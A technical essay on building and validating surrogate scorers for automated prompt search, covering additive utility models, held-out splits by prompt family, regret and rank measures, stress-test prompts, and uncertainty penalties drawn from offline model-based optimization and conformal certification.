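If an output format has a utility of 0.8 and a reasoning cue has one of −0.3, a prompt with both has a 62% chance of beating the same prompt with the default options, which have a utility of zero. A reviewer can see and dispute both numbers.

The sum can't represent options whose effects depend on each other. Suppose a reasoning cue improves answers when the model may write 32 tokens, but ruins them when the limit is 8, because the model runs out of tokens before it answers. The table shows the best additive fit to four such results.

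| Reasoning cue | Token limit | True accuracy | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 80% | 67.5% |
| No | 32 | 80% | 92.5% |
| Yes | 8 | 40% | 52.5% |
| Yes | 32 | 90% | 77.5% |

The fit estimates the cue's effect as −15 points, which is the correct average over the two limits. It therefore ranks the wrong configuration first and overestimates that configuration's score by 12.5 points, even though the training data included all four results.

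Interactions can be strong. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of alterations to the same MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by as much as 45 points, far more than from any single alteration. The order of the alterations also affected the result. An additive scorer could include terms for particular pairs, but nine components form 36 pairs, and most pairs would need several terms because the components have more than two options.

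MNL-PCO also covers only its fixed menu, so it can't rate a new sentence that a language model writes during a search. It assumes that the odds between two configurations don't depend on which others are available, which tends to be false when some options are near-copies of each other.

Saeed and colleagues tested how well MNL-PCO ranked configurations it had not seen. In simulations, its average Spearman correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for ridge regression, a penalised linear model that predicts scores directly. They then tested both methods with two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on two sentiment tasks and one news classification task. In these six settings, MNL-PCO's correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, and ridge regression did better in every one. On average, MNL-PCO ordered 59% of pairs correctly and ridge regression 62%, compared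 with 50% for random guessing.

These correlations are imprecise. Each setting had only 20 unseen configurations and five repetitions, and each configuration's score came from 80 examples, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 points at an accuracy of 80%. None of the differences between the two scorers was statistically significant. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the additive form is too restrictive for real language models. That may explain why both scorers ranked configurations poorly, but probably not why ridge regression did better, because ridge regression is also a weighted sum of features.

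MNL-PCO nevertheless selected the prompts with the highest average test accuracy in four of the six settings. It evaluated promising configurations directly during the search, so it did not depend on the scorer's ranking alone.

The utilities are also specific to the model and task. Some output formats, and the cue to reason step by step, had positive utilities with one language model and negative ones with the other. Even a stable utility can mislead readers about its cause. Saeed and colleagues counted any answer their program could not parse as wrong, so a format may have a high utility only because it makes answers easier to parse. A readable utility can also be wrong when two features nearly always appear together, like the definition and the worked example in the previous section, and a reviewer is unlikely to question the conclusion that examples help.

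## Testing the scorer before the search begins

A developer can catch many of these errors before the search starts by holding out some prompts from the scorer's training, running the language model with them, and comparing the results with the scorer's predictions. How much this test reveals depends first on which prompts the developer holds out.

### Splitting by prompt

During a search, the scorer rates new prompts on mostly new items, so the test should pair held-out prompts with held-out items. Lee and colleagues probably held out only items, which doesn't test the scorer on new prompts.

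Biologists who predict interactions between pairs of molecules face the same choice. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs by whether both, one or neither of their proteins appear in the training data. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* cites earlier work in which models did significantly better in validation when the training data included the genes in the test pairs. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* reports low scores for drugs absent from the training data, but describes them as realistic for drugs with few known interactions.

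A random split of the prompts still makes the test too easy if the prompts are rewrites of one another, because a scorer can predict a test prompt's score well when the training set contains a version that differs by one sentence. In a tree search, all prompts descend from the starting prompt, so the developer can treat each first revision and its descendants as one family. With four families, the developer trains the scorer on three, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until every family has been the test set once.

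Prompts from a separate search make a stronger test. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes a surrogate that predicts how fast versions of a graphics-processor program will run. It was trained on data from six searches and evaluated on different searches for the same tasks. Separate searches can still produce near-copies. Similarly, *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* notes that taking training and test examples from different articles did not rule out paraphrases. A developer should therefore also compare the prompts directly and drop any test prompt that nearly matches a training prompt.

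The split should also follow the direction of the search, which moves towards later and better prompts. With 30 prompts sorted by depth, the scorer could learn from the first 20 and predict the last 10. In benchmark experiments by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, a split like this exposed large errors that a random split had missed. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested prediction methods that learned from the weakest 50% or 70% of models and predicted the top 30%. All but one did worse than the plain average of a random sample of questions, on two measures of error and two of ranking. The exception starts from real results and uses predictions only to adjust them.

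Holding out the best prompts creates a small bias. Their high measured scores are partly due to luck, so an accurate scorer will seem to underrate them. The developer can avoid this by choosing the prompts on one set of items and measuring their scores on another.

### Measures for choosing a prompt

Splitting by prompt does not make pair-level accuracy a good measure, because a scorer that knows which items are hard can still be right about most pairs. The developer should instead calculate prompt-level scores and compare them using four measures:

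signed error = predicted score − true score

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

top-k overlap = (number of prompts in both the predicted and the true top k) / k

regret = true score of the best prompt − true score of the prompt with the highest prediction

Here n is the number of prompts and d is the difference between a prompt's true and predicted ranks. The rank correlation formula is Spearman's for rankings without ties. The table shows how these measures can disagree.

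| Prompt | True score | Predicted score | Signed error | True rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 83 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 82 | 82 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 81 | 80 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 72 | 88 | +16 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 70 | 71 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 65 | 66 | +1 | 6 | 6 |

The scorer selects D, which has a regret of 12 points, even though five of its six predictions are within a point of the truth and its rank correlation is 0.66. A random choice would have an average regret of 8.3. A scorer that ranked A first and the other five in reverse order would have a rank correlation of −0.14 but no regret.

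The top-2 overlap is 50%, because the predicted top two are D and A and the true top two are A and B. If the developer scored D and A directly, A would win and the regret would be zero. A developer who plans to use a shortlist should therefore calculate regret for the best prompt on the shortlist as well as for the top prediction.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a similar gap between accuracy in overall ranking and accuracy in identifying the top models. They predicted missing scores in a table of 84 language models and 133 benchmarks. When two models differed by at least 5 points on a benchmark, the predictions ordered them correctly 92.1% of the time. But on the median benchmark, the predicted top 10% contained only 72.4% of the true top 10%, even though the rankings used real scores wherever the researchers had not hidden them. With about 20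 models per benchmark, the top 10% is only about two models, so swapping two models with nearly equal scores can halve the overlap. Regret is more informative here because such a swap adds little to it.

In a real test, measured scores replace true ones, and their errors inflate regret. With an accuracy of 80% on 200 items, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If 30 prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring prompt would average 5.8 points above its true score, so any scorer would appear to have a regret of 5.8 points. Running all the prompts on the same items reduces this effect, because an unusually hard set lowers every score. The developer can also identify the best prompt on half the items and measure its lead over the scorer's choice on the other half.

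### Predicted gains and real gains

A search that revises prompts also depends on how well the scorer predicts whether a revision improves on its parent. The developer can test this by comparing predicted and real gains for pairs of parent and revision.

In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) left a prompt's words unchanged but adjusted their embeddings to raise a confidence score. The score was based mainly on the probabilities that the language model gave to the correct outputs of the prompt's worked examples. Across 12 tasks, the correlation between gains in confidence and gains in accuracy was statistically significant for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, but not for Qwen3 4B.

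Detecting duplicates was one task that weakened Qwen's correlation, because confidence rose a lot while accuracy only went from 73% to 75%. The answer was always "True" or "False", and Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that the procedure made the model surer of that format without helping it choose between the two. Another was a task on which Qwen already had perfect accuracy. The correlation became significant without these two tasks, but excluding tasks after seeing the results makes this weaker evidence. A combined test of all three models on all 12 tasks gave a p-value of 0.03.

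Qwen's average accuracy still rose from 65% to 72%, the largest gain of the three. Raising a proxy can therefore help even if the size of the increase poorly predicts the size of the benefit. The study compared tasks, not prompts for the same task, so it does not show that a prompt with a higher confidence score is better than one with a lower score. The confidence score also came from running the language model, while a surrogate scorer uses only the prompt's text.

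### Baselines at equal cost

A prediction error is hard to judge without a baseline. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, with a median error of 2.87 points. Predicting the median score on each benchmark, regardless of the model, gave an error of 4.12, so much of the apparent accuracy came from knowing the benchmark. The equivalent for prompts is the prompt-blind baseline. A scorer whose pair-level accuracy is no better than this baseline's has shown no ability to tell prompts apart.

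Random scores are the baseline for regret and top-k overlap. *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation* (2021) argues that any prediction system should beat random guessing, and that one that doesn't makes no meaningful use of information about the case. It also describes a comparison of ten systems for predicting software maintenance effort, in which a simple calculation from average productivity did not always come last.

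The hardest baseline to beat is scoring each candidate directly on a small sample, using the same total number of calls. In the legal experiment, collecting the training data took 15,000 calls, and an average search considered 140 candidates, so the same number of calls could have scored every candidate on 107 clauses. If the candidates' true accuracies are around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, scores from 107 clauses have a correlation of about 0.61 with the true accuracies. A scorer used for one search should do better than that. If the developer reuses the scorer for ten searches, 15,000 calls would cover only about 11 clauses per candidate, and the correlation to beat falls to 0.24.

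To simulate this baseline, the developer can rank the held-out prompts on a random sample of their items and check the ranking against the remaining items. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of shortened benchmarks, finds that random samples often work well but are unstable. The developer should therefore draw many samples, which requires no further calls.

Very small samples are a weak baseline. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, measured 700 prompts on about 100 examples each. Many were nearly but not fully reliable, so a few correct answers gave little information about a prompt's accuracy. A prompt with 80% accuracy answers three out of three items correctly about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

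Direct comparison can also lead a developer to reject a proxy. *GFlowPO* (2026) used training examples to score 1,000 prompts for each of six text classification tasks in two ways, by accuracy and by the probability that the language model gave to the correct answers. Accuracy correlated more strongly with test results on all six tasks, so the optimizer used it.

Combining a poor predictor's output with real results can be worse than using the real results alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that uses a small labelled sample to correct conclusions drawn from many predictions. In an analysis of deforestation with a deliberately crude predictor, the method needed 40 labelled examples to reach a conclusion that took 35 without predictions.

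### A stress set

A new search can produce strange prompts that may not resemble any of the held-out prompts from earlier searches. A stress set is a small group of deliberately unusual prompts. The developer scores them directly and compares the results with the scorer's predictions. Each kind of prompt in the table tests for a particular bias.

| Stress prompt | Example for the legal task | Bias that a large error suggests |
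|---|---|---|
| Empty | The clause with no instruction | Predictions come from the items or the average training prompt |
| Off-task | A well-written request to translate the clause | The scorer rewards good writing whatever the task |
| Contradictory | Orders to answer "fair" every time and "unfair" every time | The scorer rewards the task's vocabulary and ignores its meaning |
| Very long | A good prompt with 500 words of irrelevant legal text | The scorer rewards length |
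| Reversed-label | A good prompt with "fair" and "unfair" swapped in the answer rule | The scorer misses small changes with large effects |
| Paraphrased | Several rewordings of a good prompt | The scorer overreacts to harmless wording or ignores wording that matters |

The reversed-label prompt is especially useful for testing scorers that use embeddings. If Llama labels 85% of clauses correctly with the original prompt and follows the swapped rule perfectly, its accuracy falls to 15%. The two prompts have almost the same words, so their embeddings may be close enough for the scorer to predict about 85% for both.

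The developer has to run the stress prompts on Llama, because intuition about their effects can be wrong. Llama might ignore the swapped rule, or the irrelevant text might do no harm. In Melcer and colleagues' experiment, a false instruction improved accuracy. Predictions for paraphrases should differ about as much as the real scores do, rather than all agree.

Testing two prompts of each kind on 50 items takes 600 calls. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 7 points, which is precise enough to reveal an error of 30 points. Failures on long or contradictory prompts matter more than failures on empty ones, because long or contradictory prompts can arise from ordinary rewriting and are harder to filter, while a simple check can keep empty prompts out of a search.

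The developer should leave the stress prompts out of the overall rank correlation, because they can inflate it. Suppose a scorer ranks 30 ordinary prompts at random but correctly places six terrible ones below them. The expected rank correlation for all 36 is 0.42, though the scorer is useless for choosing among the ordinary prompts.

### Breaking the errors down

The developer should next calculate signed errors separately for fair and unfair clauses, since errors in the two classes can cancel. In a natural sample of 200 clauses, only about 22 are unfair, so a prompt's measured accuracy on them has a standard error of up to 11 points. A test with 100 clauses of each class reduces this to 5 points or less. The developer can then estimate accuracy on real contracts by weighting the result for fair clauses by 89% and the result for unfair clauses by 11%.

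Smaller groups need more data. If the 22 unfair clauses are spread evenly over CLAUDETTE's nine categories, each category has only two or three. Combining the results of 30 prompts gives more records per category, but those records still cover the same two or three clauses. The developer has to add clauses from any category that matters in practice, such as arbitration.

Plotting signed error against prompt length shows whether the scorer overrates long prompts. It may not show whether the scorer relies on length to rank prompts, because length can predict quality well in the test data. The developer can check this by measuring the share of prompt pairs that the scorer orders correctly, first among all pairs and then among pairs of similar length. If the share falls from 75% to 50%, the scorer's apparent skill probably came from length. *Paired evaluation of machine-learning models characterizes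 effects of confounders and outliers* applies similar comparisons to predictions of drug sensitivity in breast cancer cells, which depends partly on the cancer's subtype. Small changes in how the researchers paired the test samples revealed effects that ordinary evaluation had hidden.

Calibration also needs checking separately for each prompt. Suppose two prompts tested on the same items have true accuracies of 90% and 60%, and the scorer predicts a 75% chance of a correct answer for every item under both. Across all the records, predicted and observed accuracy are both 75%, so calibration looks perfect. But the scorer underrates the first prompt by 15 points and overrates the second by 15, giving them equal scores that can't be used to choose between them.

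### How much a small test can prove

A rank correlation from a few prompts is very uncertain. An approximate interval comes from converting the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), and converting the ends of the interval back. For an observed correlation of 0.6, the results are:

| Held-out prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
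| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

A test on 10 prompts can't distinguish a useless scorer from an excellent one. With 30 prompts, it can show that a scorer is unlikely to be useless, but how good the scorer is remains quite uncertain. The intervals treat the prompts as independent, so 30 prompts from a few families provide less evidence than the table suggests.

Published tests can be even smaller. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small language model to predict which training settings will suit a larger one, and reports a rank correlation of 0.90 based on five settings. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.99, and a random ranking of five settings reaches 0.90 or more about 4% of the time. The paper also describes failures at high learning rates, which worked well for the small model but could cause the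 larger one to overfit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn about small samples, after finding a correlation of 0.99 between a benchmark of professional tasks and one of web search that had only five models in common.

Testing 30 prompts on 200 items takes 6,000 calls, plus 660 if the developer has to write new prompts at 22 calls each. Those 6,000 calls are about as many as the scorer avoids in seven or eight expansions of the legal search. But Lee and colleagues may have used as many calls for their own validation, and with that many they could have tested the scorers on 30 new prompts.

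With 6,000 calls, testing more prompts on fewer items may be better. If a correlation of 0.6 is measured using 60 prompts with 100 items each, its confidence interval narrows to between 0.41 and 0.74. But each prompt's score becomes noisier, which lowers the correlation that even a perfect scorer could reach.

### Which predictions to trust

A scorer that makes large errors on some prompts may still be useful if the developer can tell which predictions are reliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on their benchmark predictions and found that eight affected both of their error measures. Predictions were more accurate for models with many known scores, for models that performed much like another model in the data, and when the training data included recent models. They were less accurate for benchmarks where scores varied widely across models.

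Zeng and Papailiopoulos then trained a second model to predict the size of each error from some of these influences and the disagreement between several prediction methods. The median error was 4.6 points over all predictions and 1.83 points over the 20% that this model rated most reliable. Some of that improvement may come from benchmarks on which all models score about the same, where accurate predictions are easy to make but don't help much in choosing a model. A prompt developer should therefore check that the predictions rated most reliable include prompts with clearly different scores.

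Their test on new models is closer to a real search. For each of 27 models, they trained the predictor only on models released earlier and gave it a few of the new model's real scores. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one real score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the prediction error because the calculation counts the real scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 21 known scores, 10 of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the other 11.

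These results suggest that a few real measurements of a new candidate are very valuable. Without them, the developer can use the number of similar training prompts as a warning sign if tests on held-out prompts confirm a link between text similarity and error.

### What a scorer can pass and still get wrong

Passing all these tests does not guarantee a good selection. A developer who adjusts the scorer after each failure gradually fits it to the test prompts, so they have to keep a final set of prompts unused until the adjustments are complete. The examples by Bastani and colleagues also show that a scorer can be accurate almost everywhere and still fail where it predicts the highest scores.

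Rare faults are the hardest to catch. Suppose the scorer greatly overrates 2% of the prompts that a search can produce. A test of 30 independent prompts has a 55% chance of including none of them, but a search with 140 independent candidates has a 94% chance of producing at least one. Even if the scorer is accurate on all 30 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is about 9.5%, or 13 of the 140 candidates.

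The search may also produce faulty prompts more often than the source of the test prompts did, because it keeps revising the prompts that the scorer rates highly. The surrogate for laser manufacturing did well in validation, but it ranked the optimizer's designs much less accurately, which became clear only when those designs were simulated.

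## Making the scorer cautious about unfamiliar prompts

Testing can reveal that a scorer makes large errors on unusual prompts, but it doesn't stop a search from selecting such a prompt. A developer can also change the scorer, or the rule for choosing among its predictions, so that a high predicted score alone isn't enough to select an unfamiliar prompt.

Most methods for making a scorer cautious about unfamiliar prompts come from offline model-based optimization, the problem of finding the best design using only a fixed set of past measurements. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field, where the designs include proteins, materials and neural networks. Researchers usually fit a model to known results, then search for the design with the highest predicted result, much as in the legal experiment. In both, the main difficulty is that the model can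 greatly overestimate designs unlike the measured ones.

A search that can take new measurements often tries uncertain designs because measuring them gives the most information. An offline search usually avoids uncertain designs because it can't take new measurements to correct a mistake. Researchers have tested the offline methods mainly on proteins, robots, materials and language models' answers. Schneider et al. and Zhang, He et al. estimated uncertainty for prompts, but their searches kept scoring prompts directly.

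### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest method needs an estimate u of the typical size of the scorer's error on each prompt. It then ranks prompts by

cautious score = prediction − c × u

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how the penalty can change the winner.

| Prompt | Prediction | u | Score with c = 0.5 | Score with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 84 | 2 | 83 | 82 |
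| Unusual | 90 | 10 | 85 | 80 |

The unusual prompt wins if c is below 0.75, and the familiar one wins if c is above it. Suppose c is 1 and the familiar prompt's true score is 83. The penalty gains the developer 5 points if the unusual prompt's true score is 78, but loses 7 if the unusual prompt is as good as predicted. The formula selects the familiar prompt in both cases because it includes no information about which high predictions are right.

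The penalty helps in the earlier example of 95 ordinary prompts with typical errors of 2 points and 5 unusual ones with typical errors of 10 points. With c = 1, the chance of selecting an unusual prompt falls from 66% to about 24%, and the selected prompt's average true lead rises from 3.1 points to 5.2. With c = 2, the figures are about 4% and 6.1 points. This calculation assumes that u is exactly right and that unusual prompts are no better on average than ordinary ones. If u were the same for every prompt, the penalty would not change the ranking.

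*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar answers when choosing among several from a language model. A second network learns to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers, so a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) ranks answers by a lower confidence bound on the reward, computed from the uncertainty in the reward model's parameters.

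*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested several penalty weights while training a language model against a reward model. With a weight of 0, the results were close to those with an ordinary reward model. A weight of 10 worked best, and with a weight of 50 the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. These values depend on the units of u, so they don't carry over to prompt selection. A prompt developer could choose c by comparing the regret from different values on held-out prompts that include some unusual ones.

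### Estimating the uncertainty

One way to estimate the uncertainty u is with an ensemble, a group of scorers trained separately on random resamples of the data or from different starting weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the scorers' predictions, and u is their standard deviation. If five scorers give a prompt 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92, the prediction is 90 and u is about 1.6.

A Gaussian process calculates u directly, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of records. This is negligible for 30 prompt-level scores, but the 15,000 individual results in the legal experiment would need 125 million times as much computation. Kim and colleagues explain that researchers often use ensembles of neural networks instead for this reason, although the ensembles' uncertainty estimates can be less reliable. Schneider and colleagues note that plain Gaussian processes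 also have limitations on raw prompt embeddings, because these have so many dimensions.

The choice between an ensemble and a Gaussian process may matter less than this suggests. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) replaced an ensemble with a Gaussian process and left the rest of its method unchanged. Over five runs per task, results improved on some tasks, notably fluorescent protein design, and got slightly worse on others.

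More seriously, the scorers in an ensemble can agree because they share an error. They are trained on the same embeddings of the same 30 prompts, so with penalised logistic regression they all give zero weight to any direction in which those prompts don't vary. Their disagreement doesn't grow as a candidate moves further in such a direction, whereas the uncertainty of a Gaussian process based on distance would.

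The refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues is consistent with this reasoning, because the logistic regression's false gain remained when they checked it with models trained on resamples. Nobody appears to have measured how often prompt scorers make the same error.

A distance rule rejects any prompt too far from the training prompts, without estimating the scorer's error. The developer can set the limit to the largest distance between any training prompt and its nearest neighbour among the others. The rule is easy to apply, but it accepts a prompt with reversed labels if the text closely resembles a good prompt. It also rejects good prompts with unusual wording, and a strict limit may keep the search close to its early, mediocre prompts.

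### Lowering predictions during training

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the scorer itself more cautious. Their procedure starts from measured designs and changes each one in 50 small steps, always in the direction that raises the scorer's current prediction. Training then lowers the predictions for the resulting designs, which the scorer may be overrating. It also raises the predictions for measured designs, so that the scorer doesn't underrate everything, and keeps fitting the measured results. The quantity to minimise is

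α × (average prediction for found designs − average prediction for measured designs) + ½ × average squared error

The scorer can still overrate unfamiliar designs if α is too small, and the search never moves away from the measured ones if α is too large. The right value depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues set a limit on the difference between the two averages and let training adjust α to meet it. Their final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training lowered the predictions. They report the best results on four of seven tasks, which included designing proteins, robots and superconducting materials.

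Prompts are text, so a search can't change them in small numerical steps. A developer could instead run a short search against the scorer, lower its predictions for the prompts that the search selects, and repeat. Because nobody has measured the selected prompts, this would lower the predictions for good ones as well as bad ones.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that the method covers only the unfamiliar designs that the first search steps reach. In a prompt search, a different way of rewriting could produce prompts that the method doesn't cover. Dao and colleagues instead limit how much the scorer's predictions change when its parameters change slightly, which doesn't require examples of unfamiliar designs. Adding this limit to existing methods improved results by up to 9.6%.

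*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examined language models trained first on fixed data and then against a reward model. It found that more conservative training in the first stage could increase exploitation of the reward model's errors in the second. The conservative training applied to the model being optimized, while in prompt selection it would apply to the scorer, so the result doesn't show that cautious scorers fail. It does suggest testing the whole search instead of assuming that more caution is safer.

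### Learning the order instead of the score

Scorers that predict a number usually learn by minimising squared error, but selection depends only on the order of their predictions.

Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, tested whether surrogates with lower squared error lead to better designs. They trained five kinds of surrogate eight times each on two tasks, designing a four-legged robot and short DNA sequences that bind to a protein. They measured each surrogate's error on high-scoring designs outside its training data and compared it with the true score of the best design it led to. The rank correlation between low error and good designs was 0.23 for the robot and −0.24 for the DNA. When they replaced squared error with a measure of how well the surrogate ordered the designs, roughly the top-k overlap averaged over all values of k, the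 correlations rose to 0.64 and 0.52.

A ranking loss trains the scorer on pairs of prompts with known scores. One common version is

loss = max(0, m − (prediction for the better prompt − prediction for the worse prompt))

where m is the lead that the better prompt should have. With m = 0.4, the loss is zero if the better prompt leads by 0.5, 0.3 if it leads by 0.1, and 0.5 if it trails by 0.1. The predictions have no fixed unit, so the developer can't read them as accuracies. Thirty prompts form 435 pairs, but these pairs still contain only 30 examples of wording.

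In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) focused training on pairs of designs with one from the top 20% and one from the rest. On five standard design tasks, their method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods, compared with 2.6 for the earlier ranking method by Tan and colleagues. Some gaps were small. On one DNA task, the two methods scored 0.686 and 0.675, each with a spread of about 0.05.

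Each method in this comparison proposed 128 designs, and its result was the true score of the best one. The comparison is therefore evidence about choosing a shortlist for measurement, not about accepting a scorer's top choice without measuring it. A prompt developer with 30 training prompts would also have only six in the top 20%, and which six could depend on luck in direct scoring.

The limited evidence on prompts doesn't favour learning from comparisons. With real language models, Saeed and colleagues' comparison-based scorer ranked unseen prompt configurations no better than a regression trained on the scores.

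### What a fixed dataset can support

Lyu and colleagues also derived limits on ranking error, which they define as the chance that a surrogate ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. Their upper bound adds the error on the training pairs, terms for the surrogate's flexibility and the limited data, and a term that grows with the distance between the training data and the best designs. Fitting the training data better does not reduce this last term. They tested the effect of distance on a function with three peaks, training surrogates on the worst 60% of the sampled points. Ranking errors became more common farther from the training data, whether the surrogates were trained with squared error or ranking losses.

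They also argue that ranking losses have stronger guarantees than squared error. If good designs beat poor ones by at least γ, they show that

ranking error ≤ (4 / γ²) × (mean squared error on good designs + mean squared error on poor designs)

With a gap of 5 points and typical errors of 2 points in both groups, the right-hand side is 1600 × 0.0008, or 1.28. Since no probability can exceed 1, this guarantees nothing, but it doesn't show that the method performs badly. Their final bound for squared error is also not directly comparable to their bound for ranking losses, because only the bound for ranking losses includes the difference between the training data and the best designs.

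*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that accuracy on most designs is not enough for offline optimization. Mathematicians have constructed problems that are easy to solve when the function is known, and whose values a model can learn accurately for most designs. But no method can reliably find a nearly optimal solution to these problems from a feasible number of past results, because the best solution depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the results don't contain enough information to identify a crucial part of that grouping.

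Qian and colleagues prove that, for several mathematical classes of problem, a surrogate only needs to be accurate on the candidates the search visits. No one has shown that prompt performance belongs to any of these classes. The result still supports testing a scorer on prompts a search produced, although changing the scorer changes which prompts the next search visits.

### Certifying individual candidates

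Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, leaves the search unchanged and checks its candidates afterwards. The method calculates the strength of the penalty from calibration designs, which are measured designs that neither trained the scorer nor guided the search. For each calibration design, it computes

s = (prediction − measured score) / u

It then finds a value q that is at least as large as 90% of these numbers, and gives each candidate a lower bound:

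lower bound = prediction − q × u

If q is 1.8, a prompt with a prediction of 88 and a u of 3 has a lower bound of 82.6. It passes if the developer requires at least 80.

The calculation works if the candidates resemble the calibration designs, but a search favours designs with high predictions. Choi therefore gives each calibration design a weight of exp(prediction / T), where a smaller T represents a search that favours high predictions more strongly. The candidate also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If the candidate's share of the total weight exceeds 10%, the candidate gets no finite bound and can't pass.

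Suppose there are 30 calibration prompts, all with a prediction of 80, and T is 5. A candidate predicted at 84 has 7% of the total weight and can receive a bound, but one predicted at 90 has 20% and can't. The method therefore gives no bound for a prompt whose prediction is too far above those of the calibration prompts, even if u is small.

Choi proves that the lower bound holds at least 90% of the time for a random candidate from the search. The proof assumes that the same design has the same distribution of results in the past data and in the search, which would be false if the developer changed the language model. It also assumes that the weights are exact and that every kind of candidate the search produces has some chance of appearing in the calibration data. A search that produces a new kind of prompt violates this last assumption.

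Even under these assumptions, the guarantee doesn't cover all candidates at once or the group that passes. The 90% also doesn't apply to the prompt with the highest lower bound, because that prompt wasn't chosen at random. In practice, the developer also has to estimate the weights, which makes the guarantee approximate.

Choi tested the method on an artificial function of one variable, with 300 candidates in each of 40 repetitions. All candidates lay outside the training range, and 41% of them met the target.

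| Rule | Candidates accepted | Share of accepted that missed the target | Lower bounds that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if the prediction meets the target | 100% | 59% | – |
| Lower bound without weights | 50% | 22.7% | 41.6% |
| Lower bound with weights | 16.7% | 0.4% | 99.0% |

The weights made the method much more reliable in this test, but it accepted only about 40% of the candidates that met the target. Requiring 95% confidence instead of 90% reduced the share accepted to 0.3%.

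The test also favoured the method because it relied on the right u and the right T, which a prompt developer would not know. Choi wrote the formulas for both the surrogate's errors and u, and made u larger where the surrogate overestimated most. The weights used the true value of T because estimating T made most of the bounds useless.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

Some scorers are language models, such as the fine-tuned Llama that Chen and colleagues used, and a developer might use the model's confidence to measure u. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) found that this confidence depends heavily on how they asked. They gave language models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its value at other locations. They measured uncertainty by the token probabilities in each answer and by how much repeated answers varied.

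They then checked whether the models were less certain where the curves that fit the known points differed more. With neutral wording, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the difference among curves was often weak or negative. A warning that many curves could fit the points raised the correlation when the model answered about one location at a time, but helped much less when it gave all its answers in one reply. An unrelated warning about describing food left the answers close to those with neutral wording.

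As Lei and Cooper revealed more points, the models' confidence first fell and then recovered. The models' final predictions could also depend on the order in which the points were revealed, whereas a Gaussian process with fixed settings made the same final predictions in any order.

These differences affected optimization. On a standard test function, GPT-4o with one-at-a-time questions found better solutions than a Gaussian process, but this advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper moved the function's best points. On a battery design task, GPT-5.4 did best with one-at-a-time questions and improved further with a warning that included general advice about batteries. Each condition had ten runs. The experiments varied the surrogate's question and did not rank candidate prompts, and most tasks had no measurement noise.

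In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models for 95% intervals around unknown quantities. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, but recalibrating them on known cases corrected this. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that both a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities depend on how they are measured. A developer who uses stated confidence or token probabilities as u should therefore test the measure with the exact wording and procedure that the search will use.

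### Testing an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate u is useful for selection if prompts with larger u tend to have larger errors. Comparing individual prompts is a noisy way to check this. Even if u is exactly right and errors are normally distributed, a prompt with twice the u of another has the smaller error about 30% of the time.

Averaging errors over groups of prompts gives a clearer result. The developer can sort 30 held-out prompts by u, split them into three groups of ten, and calculate the root-mean-square error in each group. The table shows possible results for a useful estimate and a useless one.

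| Group | Average u | Error if u is useful | Error if u is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest u | 2 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Middle | 4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Highest u | 8 | 7.1 | 5.3 |

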